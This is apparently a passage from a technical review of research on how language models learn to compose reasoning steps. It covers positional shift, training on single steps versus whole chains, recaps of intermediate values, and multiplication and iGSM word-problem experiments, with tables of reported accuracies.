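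D_pos = (1/k) × Σ P_test(f, i) × log(P_test(f, i) / P_train(f, i))

where P(f, i) is the share of programs with operation f in position i, and the sum runs over all operations and positions. The value is zero when both sets use each operation equally often in each position. It becomes large when operations that are common in some position in the test were rare there in training. A similar measure covers pairs of neighbouring operations.

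The researchers increased D_pos in steps. At the most extreme setting, three of the six operations together filled a given position more than 99% of the time in training and less than 1% of the time in the test. Accuracy fell steadily for both kinds of model as the gap widened, and it fell faster on the string functions, where equivalences encourage shortcuts. Step-by-step models were more sensitive when they encoded each token's absolute position in the text instead of its distance from other tokens. Uneven pair frequencies reduced accuracy less. On the bijections, performance held up until some pairs were missing from training altogether. The parity model, however, still performed well when positions 4 and 6 never occurred together in training.

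Uneven sampling also repeats some programs and leaves out others. At the extreme setting, the 360 training programs included only 50 distinct ones. In a control experiment, the researchers used equally few distinct programs but kept the positions balanced. The shift in positions accounted for nearly all of the decline on the bijections, while the loss of variety accounted for part of the decline on the string functions.

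Changing program length has similar effects. The step-by-step models did well on lengths close to those in training and worse on others, even though identity operations padded all the programs to the same total length. Changing the number of real operations also changes where they and the identities appear. This may help explain why the model that Yao and colleagues trained on two-hop chains of facts failed on three-hop questions, although that model also had to write a longer chain than it had seen in training.

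### New programs and new inputs

The lookup-table studies and the program studies use similar terms for different things. In the lookup-table studies, "functional equivalence" is a relation between fragments of inputs, and the tests combine those inputs in new ways. In the program studies, "composition equivalence" is a relation between whole programs, and the tests use new programs. A model could therefore do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. The direct models, for example, correctly applied familiar bijection programs to new strings but failed on every new program.

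The two ideas connect if the names of the operations are treated as part of the input. In a program of two bijections, a letter and the first operation then form a fragment, and the second operation is its context. If a test program has the operations f and g, then for each letter, at most four other first operations could supply a fragment with the same intermediate letter and an answer for g. Each of these fragments could share at most three further contexts with the original, which gives about 12 agreements in total. Models trained on 10,000 2-hop examples still failed the standard test, although their training sets contained about 33 agreements per pair. Six operations may therefore provide too little evidence for direct training, however many strings the model sees. This calculation does not come from either study, and nobody has tested it.

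### Labelling only some of the steps

These step-by-step models all learned from chains that included every intermediate result, which may be unnecessary for long chains. *Learning to Reason with Curriculum II* (Rajaraman, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines semiautomata, which update a state by applying the same rule to each new input symbol. A simple example is running parity, where the state is 0 or 1.

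For a chain of T steps, training on every state requires a number of state labels proportional to d × T in the worst case, where d measures the variety of possible rules. This is consistent with the result of Hanneke and colleagues, who counted whole chains, each with T labels, rather than individual labels.

The alternative is to cut the chain into blocks and request only the state at the end of a block. A model that can predict this state for one block can then work through the whole chain by starting each block from its previous answer. Errors add up, so for 75% accuracy over L blocks, the error per block must be at most 1/(4L). To reach this level with few labels, the method trains several models, concentrating on cases that the earlier ones got wrong, and takes a vote. With blocks of about √T steps, the number of labels grows roughly as √T. Repeatedly cutting the blocks into smaller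 ones makes it grow more slowly than any fixed power of T.

The theory requires a fixed, deterministic rule and a learner that can request any state as easily as any other. It also requires the current state to contain everything from the past that matters. Parity meets this condition because a running result replaces all the earlier bits. If a later step had to read an earlier input again, the state would have to include that input.

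### What the number depends on

The results differ too much for any single number or percentage of combinations to be sufficient:

| Task | Training | Combinations seen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 7 out of 15 bits | Written steps | 122 of 6,435 (2%) | Over 95% |
| Parity of 3 out of 10 bits, with position 5 never in second place | Written steps | 100 of 120 (83%) | 45.6% |
| Chains of five bijections | Written steps | 100 of 3,125 (3%) | Nearly perfect |
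| Chains of five bijections | Direct | 2,000 of 3,125 (64%) | Failure |
| One bijection and one permutation | Direct | 250 of 625 (40%) | Success |
| Orders of six bijections | Written steps | 576 of 720 (80%) | Nearly perfect |
| Orders of six bijections | Direct | 576 of 720 (80%) | 0% |

With written steps, the number of combinations a model must see depends mainly on how many options each step has and whether training shows each option in every place where the test uses it. The total number of possible combinations matters much less. In direct training, the result depends more on whether a new program behaves like one the model has already learned.

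The number of possible inputs to each step also matters. XOR has four and a bijection of the alphabet has 26, so a few programs applied to many strings cover them all. The second step of the non-tree task has 125,000, which is a large part of why the model needed nearly exhaustive data there even with written steps.

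## Training on single steps and restating the values they need

Most of the models described so far learned from complete chains. Training a model on separate steps and letting it join them itself would take fewer resources, but this can work only if the model can read every value the next step needs. Some training formats therefore restate those values at each step. In the non-tree task, for example, the model could copy x2 next to b before it gives the answer.

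### From single-step errors to whole chains

Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, asked how well a model can do on chains of T steps if its training data contain only separate steps. In their setting, the same model performs every step. It reads the current state, writes k symbols, adds them to the state and drops the k oldest symbols. The risk of a step is the model's average penalty on it, which rises as the model gives less probability to the correct symbols, up to a fixed maximum B. They proved that

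R ≤ (B × k / log 2) × (R1 + R2 + … + RT)

where R is the risk on the final answer and R1 to RT are the risks on the single steps.

The proof concerns only the model's first mistake. Before that mistake, the model's text is identical to the correct chain, so the chance of any mistake is at most the sum of the steps' error rates, measured on correct states. The risks limit these error rates because every wrong step carries a minimum penalty. If the model writes a wrong symbol, it assigned the correct one a probability of at most 1/2, which gives a penalty of at least log 2, or at least (log 2)/k when averaged over the step's k symbols. Whatever the model does after its first mistake, the penalty on the final answer is at most B.

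The factor in front of the sum does not depend on the length of the chain, but the sum has T terms and usually grows with T. Liang and colleagues give an example in which one mistake makes every later state wrong. With an error rate of 1% per step, a ten-step chain then fails 9.6% of the time, close to the 10% obtained by adding the step error rates.

Training on a finite sample also adds a sampling error term of order √(T/n), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of training examples per step. The sampling errors partly cancel because one model learns all the steps. Going from 4 steps to 16 doubles this term if n stays the same, and quadruples it if the total number of examples stays the same, because each step then gets fewer examples. The full formula also grows with the square root of the number of trainable weights. With millions of weights and a few thousand examples, its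 value exceeds the maximum penalty, so the formula describes how errors scale but can't be used to predict a model's accuracy.

The theorem requires each state to contain everything the next step reads, which matters especially for shared variables. The non-tree task meets this condition and has a short chain, but the risk of its second step stays high. The theorem counts any difficulty in using the state as part of that step's own risk, and the condition allows the state to include values the step should ignore, such as x1.

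### Atom-Task

Liang and colleagues tested their theory on Atom-Task, in which a model applies a series of operations to a string of Greek letters. The five operations are reversing the string, swapping letters in fixed pairs, duplicating each letter, removing consecutive duplicates, and moving the first letter to the end. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on three datasets with about 5,000 steps each. The first contains single steps, and the second contains three-step chains. The third mixes three-step chains with five-step chains that use at most two different operations.

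| Training data | Training | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single steps | Written steps | 91.8% | 63.1% | 36.3% | 22.3% |
| 3-step chains | Written steps | 99.3% | 95.7% | 88.9% | 79.3% |
| 3- and 5-step chains | Written steps | 100% | 97.9% | 94.0% | 90.4% |
| Single steps | Direct | 10.9% | 7.0% | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| 3-step chains | Direct | 75.9% | 30.2% | 11.0% | 5.1% |
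| 3- and 5-step chains | Direct | 51.0% | 26.6% | 12.2% | 5.7% |

Training on single steps was enough for short chains but not for long ones. If every step were equally likely to fail, 91.8% on three steps would imply about 77% on nine, but the model scored only 22.3%, so the steps must become harder in longer chains. Duplication can make the strings longer than any in training, and the list of remaining operations is longer too. A second version of Liang and colleagues' theorem covers such cases by adding a term for the mismatch between the steps in training and those in the chain.

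The models probably also had help joining the steps from a worked example in the prompt. The main tests presumably included one, because their results exactly match the one-example results in a separate test that varied the number of examples. Without an example, the model trained on three-step chains scored 82.5% on seven steps, compared with 88.9% with one.

To test new combinations, the researchers left one operation out of all multi-step training chains, so that the model saw it only on its own. Each of these datasets had 4,000 single steps, 600 three-step chains and 400 five-step chains. The table shows accuracy with written steps:

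| Operation seen only on its own | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps | 9 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse | 99.5% | 97.1% | 92.7% | 87.1% |
| Move first letter to end | 96.5% | 91.9% | 86.9% | 80.1% |
| Remove duplicates | 97.9% | 93.3% | 86.2% | 76.7% |
| Swap letters | 96.8% | 90.7% | 84.3% | 70.7% |
| Duplicate | 93.6% | 84.8% | 76.7% | 66.7% |

Some test chains may not contain the operation in question. If the researchers drew operations uniformly, about half of the three-step chains and 87% of the nine-step chains do. In that case, the model in the last row must still have solved at least 61% of the nine-step chains that include duplication. Small transformers did much worse on string programs when their training data did not include an operation in every position. Qwen3-4B had extensive pretraining, and the Atom-Task format names the operation and repeats its input string at every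 step, which may make the operation's position in the chain less important.

### Removing the restated state

In the full format, each step lists the remaining operations and the current string, then gives the new string and the shortened list. Liang and colleagues removed the remaining operations and the repeated input from the steps and trained the models again. The figures are averages over the five datasets that each leave one operation out of the chains:

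| Format | 3 steps | 5 steps | 7 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| State restated at each step | 96.9% | 91.6% | 85.4% |
| State not restated | 95.6% | 89.3% | 67.6% |

Restating the state makes a small difference for chains no longer than those in training and a large one for seven-step chains. Results without the restated state also varied more between runs. When the letter-swapping operation was left out of the chains, for instance, accuracy on seven steps averaged 60.7%, with a standard deviation of 20 points.

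Even without a restated state, the model in Liang and colleagues' experiment could read everything it needed, because the problem listed all the operations and the previous step ended with the current string. But it had to work out how far along the list it was. Restating the state removed this search, and doing so evidently matters more as chains grow longer. This differs slightly from their conclusion that each state must carry complete information.

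Accuracy also hardly changed when the researchers corrupted up to 20% of the steps in the training chains by deleting or altering two of each step's four parts. In Yao and colleagues' experiments on invented facts, however, even a small share of wrong bridge entities did serious harm. A likely reason is that thousands of examples show how to reverse a string, while only a few questions use any particular fact. Random table entries resemble facts in this respect, so results on rules such as reversal may not carry over to the non-tree task.

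### Grade-school arithmetic

Liang and colleagues also used GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school word problems. They fine-tuned two models on 30,000 problems from another dataset, MetaMathQA:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | Trained with written steps | Trained on answers only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.5% | 39.1% | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 64.4% | 79.2% | 19.4% |

Direct training made Qwen2.5 much worse, presumably because it taught the model to stop writing steps. Accuracy stayed within three points of these results when the training problems differed from GSM8K in topic, number of steps or size of the answer.

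These experiments provide little evidence about training on separate steps, because the training data contained complete solutions. The two datasets are also closely related, and Liang and colleagues describe the test as a shift within one family of problems. The results support the general value of written steps in arithmetic, but don't show that a model can combine steps it learned separately into a solution.

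### How finely to write the steps

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond In-Distribution Success*, varied how many of the steps appear in the training text. They used three tasks:

- Find the length of the longest increasing subsequence of a list, meaning the most numbers one can pick in order so that each is larger than the last. Training lists had 4 or 16 numbers and test lists had 10.
- Count the ways to reach a position in jumps of 1, 2 or 3 when some positions are forbidden. Training problems had 20 or 40 positions and test problems had 30.
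- Work out linear equations from data and use them to calculate an unknown value. The test problems had different numbers of variables and equations from those in training.

For the first two tasks, they trained a six-layer transformer from scratch. For the equations, they fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini, a small language model from Microsoft, and ran two versions of the task, here called A and B.

| Task | Direct, familiar sizes | Direct, new sizes | Written steps, familiar sizes | Written steps, new sizes |
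|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subsequence | 97% | 14% | 99.5% | 75% |
| Counting paths | 83% | 21% | 100% | 81% |
| Equations A | 39% | 2% | 100% | 95.9% |
| Equations B | 49% | 12.6% | 95% | 90.5% |

In the first two tasks, the test sizes lie between the training sizes, so direct training failed even though the test problems were no longer than the longest training problems. With 10 million training examples, its accuracy on new sizes rose to only about 30%. The test in these two tasks was stricter for models trained with written steps, because the researchers also checked their intermediate results.

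Wang and colleagues varied the detail of the training chains by keeping each step with a probability of 30%, 50%, 70% or 100%. Accuracy on new sizes was best at 70% and 100%, and poor at 30% and 50%. Random omission makes chains inconsistent as well as shorter, since a model can't predict which step will be missing. This inconsistency probably doesn't fully explain the lower accuracy, because leaving out a fixed portion of the steps also reduced accuracy on new sizes considerably in preliminary experiments.

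Two of these tasks clearly reuse intermediate values. In one, the number of ways to reach position 5 is the sum of the numbers for positions 4, 3 and 2, so one count can be used in three later ones. In the other, the best subsequence ending at one number can be the start of several longer ones. The models still did well on new sizes with written steps, so reuse is not an obstacle in every task. But each step here adds a few numbers or picks the largest, and a model can learn such a rule without seeing every possible input.

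### Recaps of earlier values

In the subsequence task, each written step begins by copying the earlier numbers it depends on. Wang and colleagues call this a "recap" and give two reasons for it. A transformer may attend too little to distant text, so the chain should repeat the needed values nearby. Irrelevant symbols between the needed values can also slow learning, even in nearby text.

Their mathematical support for both claims is weak. For distant text, they derive a limit on attention that grows with distance, then replace it with one that shrinks, citing "empirical observations". For irrelevant symbols, they use a linear model in which an irrelevant input happens to correlate with a relevant one in a small sample. The correlation changes the learning signal, but they don't prove that it always weakens the signal.

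The experimental evidence comes from the equation task. In one example, the model finds two coefficients, K1 and K2, by solving two simultaneous equations. It restates both equations after simplifying them and restates the finished equation before using it. K2 is a shared variable here, because the model needs it once to find K1 and again to calculate the final value. The researchers compared training with and without recaps:

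| Task | Format | Accuracy on training problems | Accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equations A | With recaps | 97.4% | 94.7% |
| Equations A | Without recaps | 43.6% | 12.6% |
| Equations B | With recaps | 99.7% | 95.2% |
| Equations B | Without recaps | 63.8% | 55.8% |

Wang and colleagues write that accuracy on version A with recaps is 97.4% on both training and new problems, but their table lists 94.7% for the new ones.

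Without recaps, the model also did badly on its training problems, so most of the difference is in how well it learned the task at all. In version B, it lost only 8 points between training problems and new ones. The non-tree model, by contrast, fitted its training examples but failed on new combinations. The recap experiment is therefore good evidence that restating values makes a long calculation easier to learn, but only weak evidence about path ambiguity.

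### How well single steps cover a chain

Developers can also train models on separate steps with reinforcement learning. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, analysed when success on single steps guarantees success on a chain. They call each type of step a skill, and showed that

probability of failure ≤ C × ε

where ε is the model's error rate on the single-step training tasks and C is the coverage factor. To find C, take each situation (a skill and the input it receives) and divide the average number of times it comes up in a correct chain by its share of the training tasks. C is the largest of these ratios.

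C is at least T, because a chain has T situations while the shares in training add up to 1. With ten steps, perfectly matched training data and an error rate of 1%, the model fails on at most 10% of chains. But suppose one situation comes up in every chain and makes up only 1% of the training tasks. C is then at least 100, and a model with the same 1% error rate could fail every chain by making all its mistakes in that situation.

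The guarantee can hold when skills form a single path, because only one step is ready at a time and a single-step training task can reproduce that situation exactly. In a general graph, several steps may be ready at once, for example when a problem splits into two halves that a later step combines. The model then has to choose which step to do next, but single-step tasks never include such a choice. Because these situations are absent from the training data, C has no finite value, and even a model that makes no errors on single steps could fail. A step that combines two branches may also receive pairs of inputs that were rare in training, which makes C larger.

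A shared variable does not by itself create a choice between paths. In He and colleagues' graphs, each node is an application of a skill, and x2 is part of the problem statement, so the non-tree task is a single path that applies f1 and then f2. The guarantee applies if the single-step training tasks include every combination of b, x2 and x3 that can occur.

However, the proof assumes that the model's error rate in a given situation does not depend on the surrounding text. In the non-tree task, this means that the model must respond to b, x2 and x3 in the same way whatever x1 is, which excludes the most likely cause of the remaining errors. He and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption makes their guarantee optimistic.

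### Reinforcement learning on steps and on whole tasks

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct either on single steps or on whole tasks, with a reward only for a correct final answer. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

| Task | Trained on single steps | Trained on whole tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated insertions into a data structure | Slight improvement on whole tasks | Clear improvement |
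| Mixed insertions and deletions | Little or no improvement | Clear improvement |
| Building a segment tree | Accuracy soon falls to near zero as length grows | Much better, but also falls sharply |

The data structures in the first two tasks include arrays, heaps and search trees. A segment tree repeatedly splits a list in half, calculates a summary of each part, and combines the summaries. All the models did almost perfectly on its single steps, so their failures came from putting the steps together.

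Branching may not be the only reason, since the answers are also longer. For a list of 30 numbers, the answer has 59 nodes with six numbers each, so 354 numbers must all be correct. The final answers in the array tasks have at most 60 numbers. Testing a long task with an equally long answer but no branches would show how much the branches contribute.

He and colleagues also trained a model on written solutions to the mixed tasks. In the array version, each step wrote out the whole updated array, so the full state appeared right before the next step. The model did well on problems of familiar length, but its accuracy fell sharply on longer ones, where reinforcement learning worked better. Writing out the full state at each step is therefore not enough to ensure success on longer problems.

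Learning single steps first can still be useful. Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, taught a small model to answer some questions from facts it had memorized and others from facts in the prompt, writing its steps in both cases. They then tested it on questions that required both kinds of fact:

| Supervised training | Familiar sequences of relations | New sequences | Sequences with a new relation |
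|---|---|---|---|
| Each skill separately | 35.2% | 28.2% | 24.1% |
| Combined questions | 90.3% | 76.3% | 18.4% |

The separate skills did not combine well by themselves. But after reinforcement learning on combined questions, the model that had first learned both skills improved greatly, while the one that had started with combined questions gained almost nothing. Both studies suggest that a model needs some practice on whole tasks, even if it already knows the steps.

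### What restating x2 would change

If the target in the non-tree task were b, x2, x3, t instead of b, t, the values needed for the last step would all come right before the answer. The results on Atom-Task and the equations suggest that this helps in long texts, where a model may lose track of those values. But the text in the non-tree task is only five symbols long, including the answer, so x2 is probably not hard to find.

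When x2 is restated, the last step still depends on three values, and its table is just as large. The copy also doesn't show the model that x1 no longer matters, because few second-table entries appear in the training data with more than one value of x1, and copying x2 into each example doesn't change that. The model might rely more on the nearby copies, but little in the examples favors doing so.

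Hiding x1 would address this problem directly. The rule that Liang and colleagues use for updating the state happens to hide it. If the state holds three symbols and each step writes one, then x1, x2, x3 becomes x2, x3, b. In *How Far Can Transformers Reason?*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) proposed a similar "inductive scratchpad", in which a model learns only how to get from one state to the next. Models trained this way on parity problems with up to 30 bits could solve problems with 50 to 55. Ordinary scratchpads with the same kind of supervision generalized less well to longer problems.

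If x1 were hidden, the last step of a test item would look exactly like a training example whenever its table entry had appeared in training, so the model could answer from memory. It would still have to guess the entries it had not seen. The designer of the format would also have to know in advance that x1 is no longer needed, and in many real problems working that out is part of the solver's task.

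An experiment could compare the original format, one that restates x2 and x3, and one that restates them and also hides x1, using only test items whose table entries occurred in training. If restating the values alone raised accuracy to that of the 2-hop task, the difficulty with the original format would be bringing the right values together. If accuracy rose only when x1 was hidden, the model's main problem would be learning what to ignore.

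## Arithmetic problems that reuse their quantities

The non-tree task has one shared variable, but ordinary arithmetic often has many, because a calculation may use the same number in several steps. In early experiments, models trained on long multiplication with written steps failed on numbers longer than those in training, but a small model trained on artificial school word problems could solve problems that needed more steps than any it had seen.

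### 23 × 47 as a computation graph

Long multiplication breaks 23 × 47 into these steps:

| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 × 7 | 21: write 1, carry 2 |
| 2 | 2 × 7 + 2 | 16, which completes 161 |
| 3 | 3 × 4 | 12: write 2, carry 1 |
| 4 | 2 × 4 + 1 | 9, which completes 92 |
| 5 | 161 + 920 | 1,081 |

Each of the four digits is a factor in two products, so all four are shared variables. Some intermediate results are shared too, such as the 21 from step 1, which supplies both a digit to write and the carry for step 2.

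Multiplication reuses digits more as the numbers get longer. Multiplying an m-digit number by an n-digit number takes m × n single-digit products, and each digit of the first number enters n of them. For two four-digit numbers, there are 16 products and each digit enters four. When numbers are added, each digit enters only one column sum, however long the numbers are.

### Multiplication in *Faith and Fate*

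In 2023, Dziri and colleagues found that GPT-4 solved 59% of three-digit by three-digit multiplications. They also fine-tuned two versions of the older GPT-3. They trained one without written steps, on about 1.8 million problems of up to four digits by two. They trained the other on problems of up to three digits by two, with a scratchpad that showed every one-digit product and carry. Both versions were nearly perfect on new problems of the sizes they had trained on but failed on larger ones. Training for much longer did not help.

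The researchers trained GPT-3 on about 80% of all problems of the familiar sizes, so its success at those sizes is weak evidence of how much data it needed. The largest training set for the non-tree task covered a similar share of the permitted combinations, but accuracy on that task stayed below 100% even with written steps. GPT-3 evidently did well at familiar sizes despite the shared digits, although it also had the advantage of pretraining.

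Larger numbers also mean longer texts and more steps, so the failure on them is not good evidence against reuse either. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) tested models including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 on sums of two numbers with up to 100 digits. Most already made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits, even though addition uses each digit in only one column.

Dziri and colleagues explain their results by "linearized subgraph matching", meaning that a model matches pieces of calculations to its training data instead of applying a general procedure. For each number in the model's working, they collected all the steps leading up to it and counted how often the same piece of calculation occurred in training. The pieces occurred more often in training for problems the model got right. This is only a correlation, and pieces with fewer inputs are likely to be both more common and easier.

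The models also used shortcuts. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, and knowing both first digits removes about 79% of the uncertainty about the first digit of the product. Models often got the first and last digits right when the whole answer was wrong.

To find where the working went wrong, the researchers distinguished local errors, in which the model miscalculates from correct inputs, from propagation errors, in which it calculates correctly from wrong inputs. Propagation errors were usually more common. A shared value can lead to more of them, because a mistake in it affects every step that uses it.

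However, the working did not always determine the answer. On four-digit by two-digit problems, which were larger than any in scratchpad training, 82.3% of the correct final answers came after working that contained at least one error.

Dziri and colleagues also proved that independent errors accumulate with problem size, as they do over the steps of a longer chain. A model that gets 1% of one-digit products wrong would fail on about 4% of two-digit by two-digit problems and 22% of five-digit by five-digit ones. But this decline is gradual. A model that solves 99% of problems requiring six products should still solve about 98.5% of those requiring nine, so the sharp drop on problems larger than those in training must mean that the individual steps became less reliable.

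### Training that makes multiplication learnable

Later work showed that a very small transformer can learn multiplication from a tiny share of the possible problems. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer model from scratch on 80,800 four-digit by four-digit problems. But with direct training, the model solved less than 1% of new problems, and a 12-layer model did no better.

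The same two-layer model reached 100% with implicit chain of thought. Its training texts initially included written working, with the partial products and running sums. At each epoch, the researchers deleted eight more symbols from the start of this working, until only the problem and the answer remained and the model answered directly.

There are 81 million problems of this size, so the training set contained 0.1% of them. Each digit in these problems enters four products, so problems that reuse their quantities do not always require nearly exhaustive training data.

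To see why direct training failed, it helps to work out the product one column at a time. Bai and colleagues define the total for column k, counting from the right, as

ĉ_k = (sum of all products a_i × b_j with i + j = k) + carry from column k − 1

where a_i and b_j are the digits of the two numbers. The last digit of this total goes into the answer, and the rest is the next carry. For 23 × 47:

| Column | Products | Carry in | Total | Digit written |
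|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units | 3 × 7 = 21 | 0 | 21 | 1 |
| Tens | 3 × 4 + 2 × 7 = 26 | 2 | 28 | 8 |
| Hundreds | 2 × 4 = 8 | 2 | 10 | 0 |
| Thousands | none | 1 | 1 | 1 |

When two four-digit numbers are multiplied, the middle digits of the result depend on the most digit-by-digit products. With direct training, the model quickly learned the two lowest digits and the highest one, and later the third-lowest. It never learned the four in the middle, and changing a digit of the problem showed that its predictions for them did not depend on all the input digits they should.

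In the first of the successful model's two layers, each attention head picked out a pair of digits and stored information about their product at some position in the text. The second layer collected the stored products needed for the next digit of the answer. The model could therefore use one digit in several products without confusing them.

Bai and colleagues then trained a model without written steps but with the extra objective of predicting the column total for each digit of the answer. It reached 99% accuracy, so the architecture can represent the calculation, but models don't learn it through ordinary direct training. However, the extra objective is specific to multiplication, and its designer has to know which intermediate value matters.

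Reinforcement learning can also help if some of the earlier training data contain written steps. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) trained models on multiplication examples, some with written steps and others with only the answer. When only 10% or 25% of the examples included steps, the models' most likely responses were almost always wrong at first, but reinforcement learning raised their accuracy to 100%. In some runs, accuracy on randomly sampled responses jumped to about the share of examples with steps. This would be expected if the models were right whenever they wrote the steps but seldom wrote them.

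These methods were tested on problems of fixed size. Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, instead aimed for a rule that works at any length. The method places the product of every pair of binary digits on a grid. A network with only 321 parameters then repeatedly updates every cell from its immediate neighbours until the products have been added up. After training on numbers of 2 to 6 bits, the network made no errors in tests with up to 4,096 bits.

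Transformers trained on the same grid also learned the single update perfectly but failed when they had to repeat it on larger grids. A model therefore has to apply a step reliably many times, not just learn it.

Wei concludes that multiplication seems to require distant digits to interact only because of how researchers present it. But the grid also removes the difficulty of reusing digits. It already contains every product of two digits, so the network never has to read a digit several times and only has to add and carry.

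### Multiplication by current models

Written reasoning still makes a large difference for much bigger models. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) compared multiplication with different amounts of reasoning, counting an answer as correct if its first 15 significant digits were right:

| Model | Minimal or no reasoning | Maximal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
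| GPT-5 | 14.2% | 97.8% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.2% | 64.2% |
| DeepSeek v3.1 | 20.2% | 63.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 20.6% | 42.2% |

Most models tested in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) solved over 90% of three-digit multiplications without written steps, but even the frontier models could not solve five-digit ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that frontier models stayed above 50% accuracy up to eight digits, and that all models failed at 15. Large numbers caused much less trouble in addition. This fits the idea that reusing quantities makes a problem harder, but multiplying 15-digit numbers also takes 225 one-digit products, while adding them takes only 15 column sums.

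In *LLM Mental Math*, an informal test updated in June 2026, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 answered all 35 questions correctly, including products of two nine-digit numbers. No model had solved the nine-digit problem in May 2025. The test doesn't separate direct answers from answers after hidden reasoning, so its results don't contradict the five-digit limit for answers without written steps.

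### School problems with a dependency graph

Ye, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, built iGSM, a generator of word problems. It creates a graph of related quantities, such as the number of backpacks in each classroom, and then describes each relationship in a sentence. The sentences appear in random order, and some describe quantities that are not needed to find the answer. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so each result is replaced by its remainder after division by 23. For example, 17 + 13 gives 7 instead of 30.

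One of their easier problems asks how many backpacks there are in a school called Central High. The solution has seven steps:

| Quantity | Calculation | Later uses |
|---|---|---|
| Daypacks per dance studio (p) | 17 | 1 |
| Messenger backpacks per film studio (W) | 13 | 3 |
| Film studios in Central High (B) | p + W = 7 | 2 |
| Temporary sum (R) | W + B = 20 | 1 |
| Daypacks per film studio (g) | 12 + R = 9 | 1 |
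| All backpacks per film studio (w) | g + W = 22 | 1 |
| Backpacks in Central High | B × w = 16 | Answer |

The value W reaches the answer by four routes, so this small problem has more path ambiguity than the non-tree task. The problem's six values before the answer are used nine times in later steps, compared with six times in a tree.

The other problems vary in how much they reuse quantities. The generator lets each stated quantity depend on up to four randomly chosen sources, and totals such as "all backpacks per film studio" often depend on quantities that other steps also use. But these rules don't guarantee that every problem reuses a quantity.

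The researchers trained a 12-layer version of GPT-2 from scratch on problems with complete written solutions. It was 99% accurate on new problems of the same kind. Even if only half of the test problems reused quantities and all the errors were on those, its accuracy on them would be 98%. A more direct check would use the released generator to compare accuracy on problems with the same number of steps but different amounts of reuse.

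The model could not have memorized the solutions. Problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion possible solution patterns, not counting differences in numbers and names, and the researchers kept the patterns used for testing out of the training data. The model also generalized to longer problems. A version trained on problems with up to 15 operations was tested on problems with 20 to 23, and another trained on up to 21 was tested on 28 to 32.

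The task was difficult for larger general models at the time. Ye, Xu and colleagues (2025), in the conference version of *Physics of Language Models*, tested GPT-4o with five worked examples and easier arithmetic, modulo 5. Its accuracy fell from 100% on three operations to 50% on 11, where always answering 0 would have scored 30%. Because GPT-4o had seen only those five examples, the comparison shows the value of training on the task.

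### Working out what to calculate

The written solutions contain only the quantities needed for the answer, each calculated before it is used. Writing a correct first step therefore requires some information about the later steps. The trained model almost always avoided unnecessary calculations, which suggests that it had identified the necessary quantities before writing the first step.

Ye and colleagues looked for this plan with probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read particular facts from a model's internal states. Before the model wrote anything, the probes could detect which quantities the solution would need. When the question came last, they could also detect, before the model had seen the question, which quantities depended on which.

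A probe can find information that a model never uses, so this alone does not prove planning. But the researchers could also predict some of the model's mistakes from its internal states before it began to write, which links those states to what it did next.

This planning may also explain why depth mattered. A 16-layer model solved longer problems than a 4-layer model with twice as many parameters, even though both wrote out their steps. Writing out a step stores its result in the text, but the model's layers still have to determine which step to write next.

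Davis (2024), in *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models*, objects that the problems are extremely unnatural and that the iGSM paper claims too much about language models. This is a good reason not to treat 99% on iGSM as a measure of ability in school mathematics. It matters less for the narrower question of whether a transformer can learn to handle shared quantities, because one clear success is enough to show that it can.

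### Why addition is easier than a random table

Chang and colleagues propose three mechanisms by which models might generalize. The first matches functionally equivalent fragments. The second uses a property of a function, such as a + b = b + a. The third, shared-operator generalization, reuses one operation at several places in a calculation. Chang and colleagues designed the random tables in their experiments to leave only the first mechanism available, while arithmetic allows all three.

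Addition even makes matching easier. Suppose the non-tree task used addition modulo 23, so that b = x1 + x2 and t = b + x2 + x3. The pairs (1, 4) and (3, 3) differ in both b and x2, but both give b + x2 = 9, so they produce the same answer for every x3. Each pair (x1, x2) has 22 such counterparts, one for every other value of x2. With random tables of the same size, each pair would have only about one. The second route still exists, but addition combines the two effects of x2 into a single number.

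Properties of addition reduce what a model has to learn. A full table for addition modulo 23 has 529 entries, and treating a + b and b + a as the same leaves 276. A model can also represent numbers as points on a circle and add them by rotation, which lets it solve sums it has never seen. Bai and colleagues found a related pattern in their successful multiplication model, whose internal states for the ten digits closely followed a few periodic functions. The failed model's states showed no obvious pattern.

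Models can also learn a property of the answer without learning the whole calculation. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, tested small models that answered multiplication problems directly. When Qwen3.5-2B got the tens digit wrong, the digit it gave still had the correct parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% expected by chance. Models from the Llama and Gemma families did not show this pattern, so it is not a general feature of how transformers multiply.

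Sharing an operation gives the model far more practice with each entry. The 80,800 problems of Bai and colleagues contain about 1.3 million one-digit products, and the single-digit multiplication table has only 100 entries, so each entry comes up about 13,000 times on average. By contrast, in the largest training set for the non-tree task, most of the second-table entries that appear do so only once.

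The iGSM solutions have the same advantage, because every step applies one of a few operations to two numbers. To add three numbers, the solution first writes the sum of two, as with R in the example. A quantity can therefore be used many times later without creating a step that needs a large table, like the last step in the non-tree task.

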